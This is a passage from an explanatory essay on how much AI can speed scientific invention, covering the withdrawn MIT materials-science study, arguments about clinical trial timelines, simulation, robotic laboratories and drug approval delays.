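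Counts of papers and citations don't measure invention, and the study that seemed to link AI to actual products is no longer credible. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a company that had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists, team by team in random order. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more new product prototypes. Leading economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for its removal from the public archive where he had posted it.

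Without this paper, there is a large gap in the evidence. Random assignment would have addressed the problem that better scientists may choose to use AI, and the figures covered the whole process from discovery to product. Arguments written before May 2025 that cite the paper for a measured gain in invention have lost that support. MIT's announcement means the paper gives no reason to think AI helps materials scientists, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help them.

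### Cutting the physical time

Optimists reply that laboratories and trials are slow partly because people design them badly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade" also relies on machines choosing experiments much better than people do.

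Amodei thinks many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Finding patients often takes longer than treating them, so needing fewer could save years. But a more effective drug doesn't shorten the treatment itself. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years still takes five years, unless doctors can trust an earlier sign such as a blood test.

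Covid vaccines showed how much time people can save when they try. BioNTech began designing its vaccine in January 2020, and Britain authorised it in December. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, companies overlapped stages of testing that are normally done in sequence, and so many people were catching the virus that the trials produced results quickly. More intelligence would not make cases of a rare disease more common, so it could not speed up trials in that last way.

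Simulation could replace some experiments. It works best where scientists know the underlying physics, as with many properties of crystals. Nobody can simulate a whole human body well enough to tell whether a drug will damage the liver after six months. A better simulation would need more measurements of real people, which are slow to collect.

Robotic laboratories have the best measured results so far. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 designed experiments for a largely automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost of production by 40 per cent. This is a useful invention in a physical science, but the problem was a favourable one because each reaction takes hours, a machine can measure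 the yield, and robots can run a thousand reactions at once. Robots can't shorten a study of ageing in mice in the same way, because the researchers have to wait for the mice to age.

A slow process can also produce inventions at a high rate. Suppose every drug still spent nine years in testing, but ten times as many good candidates entered testing each year from 2027. Patients would notice little until 2036, but from then on ten times as many new drugs would arrive each year. Hospitals would have to find enough patients for all those trials, which might be the next bottleneck.

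The delay makes drug approval figures hard to interpret. American regulators approved about 50 new drugs a year from 2023 to 2025, about as many as before, but researchers had designed nearly all of them before language models could do any research. If AI is now producing much better drug candidates, the effect is unlikely to appear in approvals before the 2030s.
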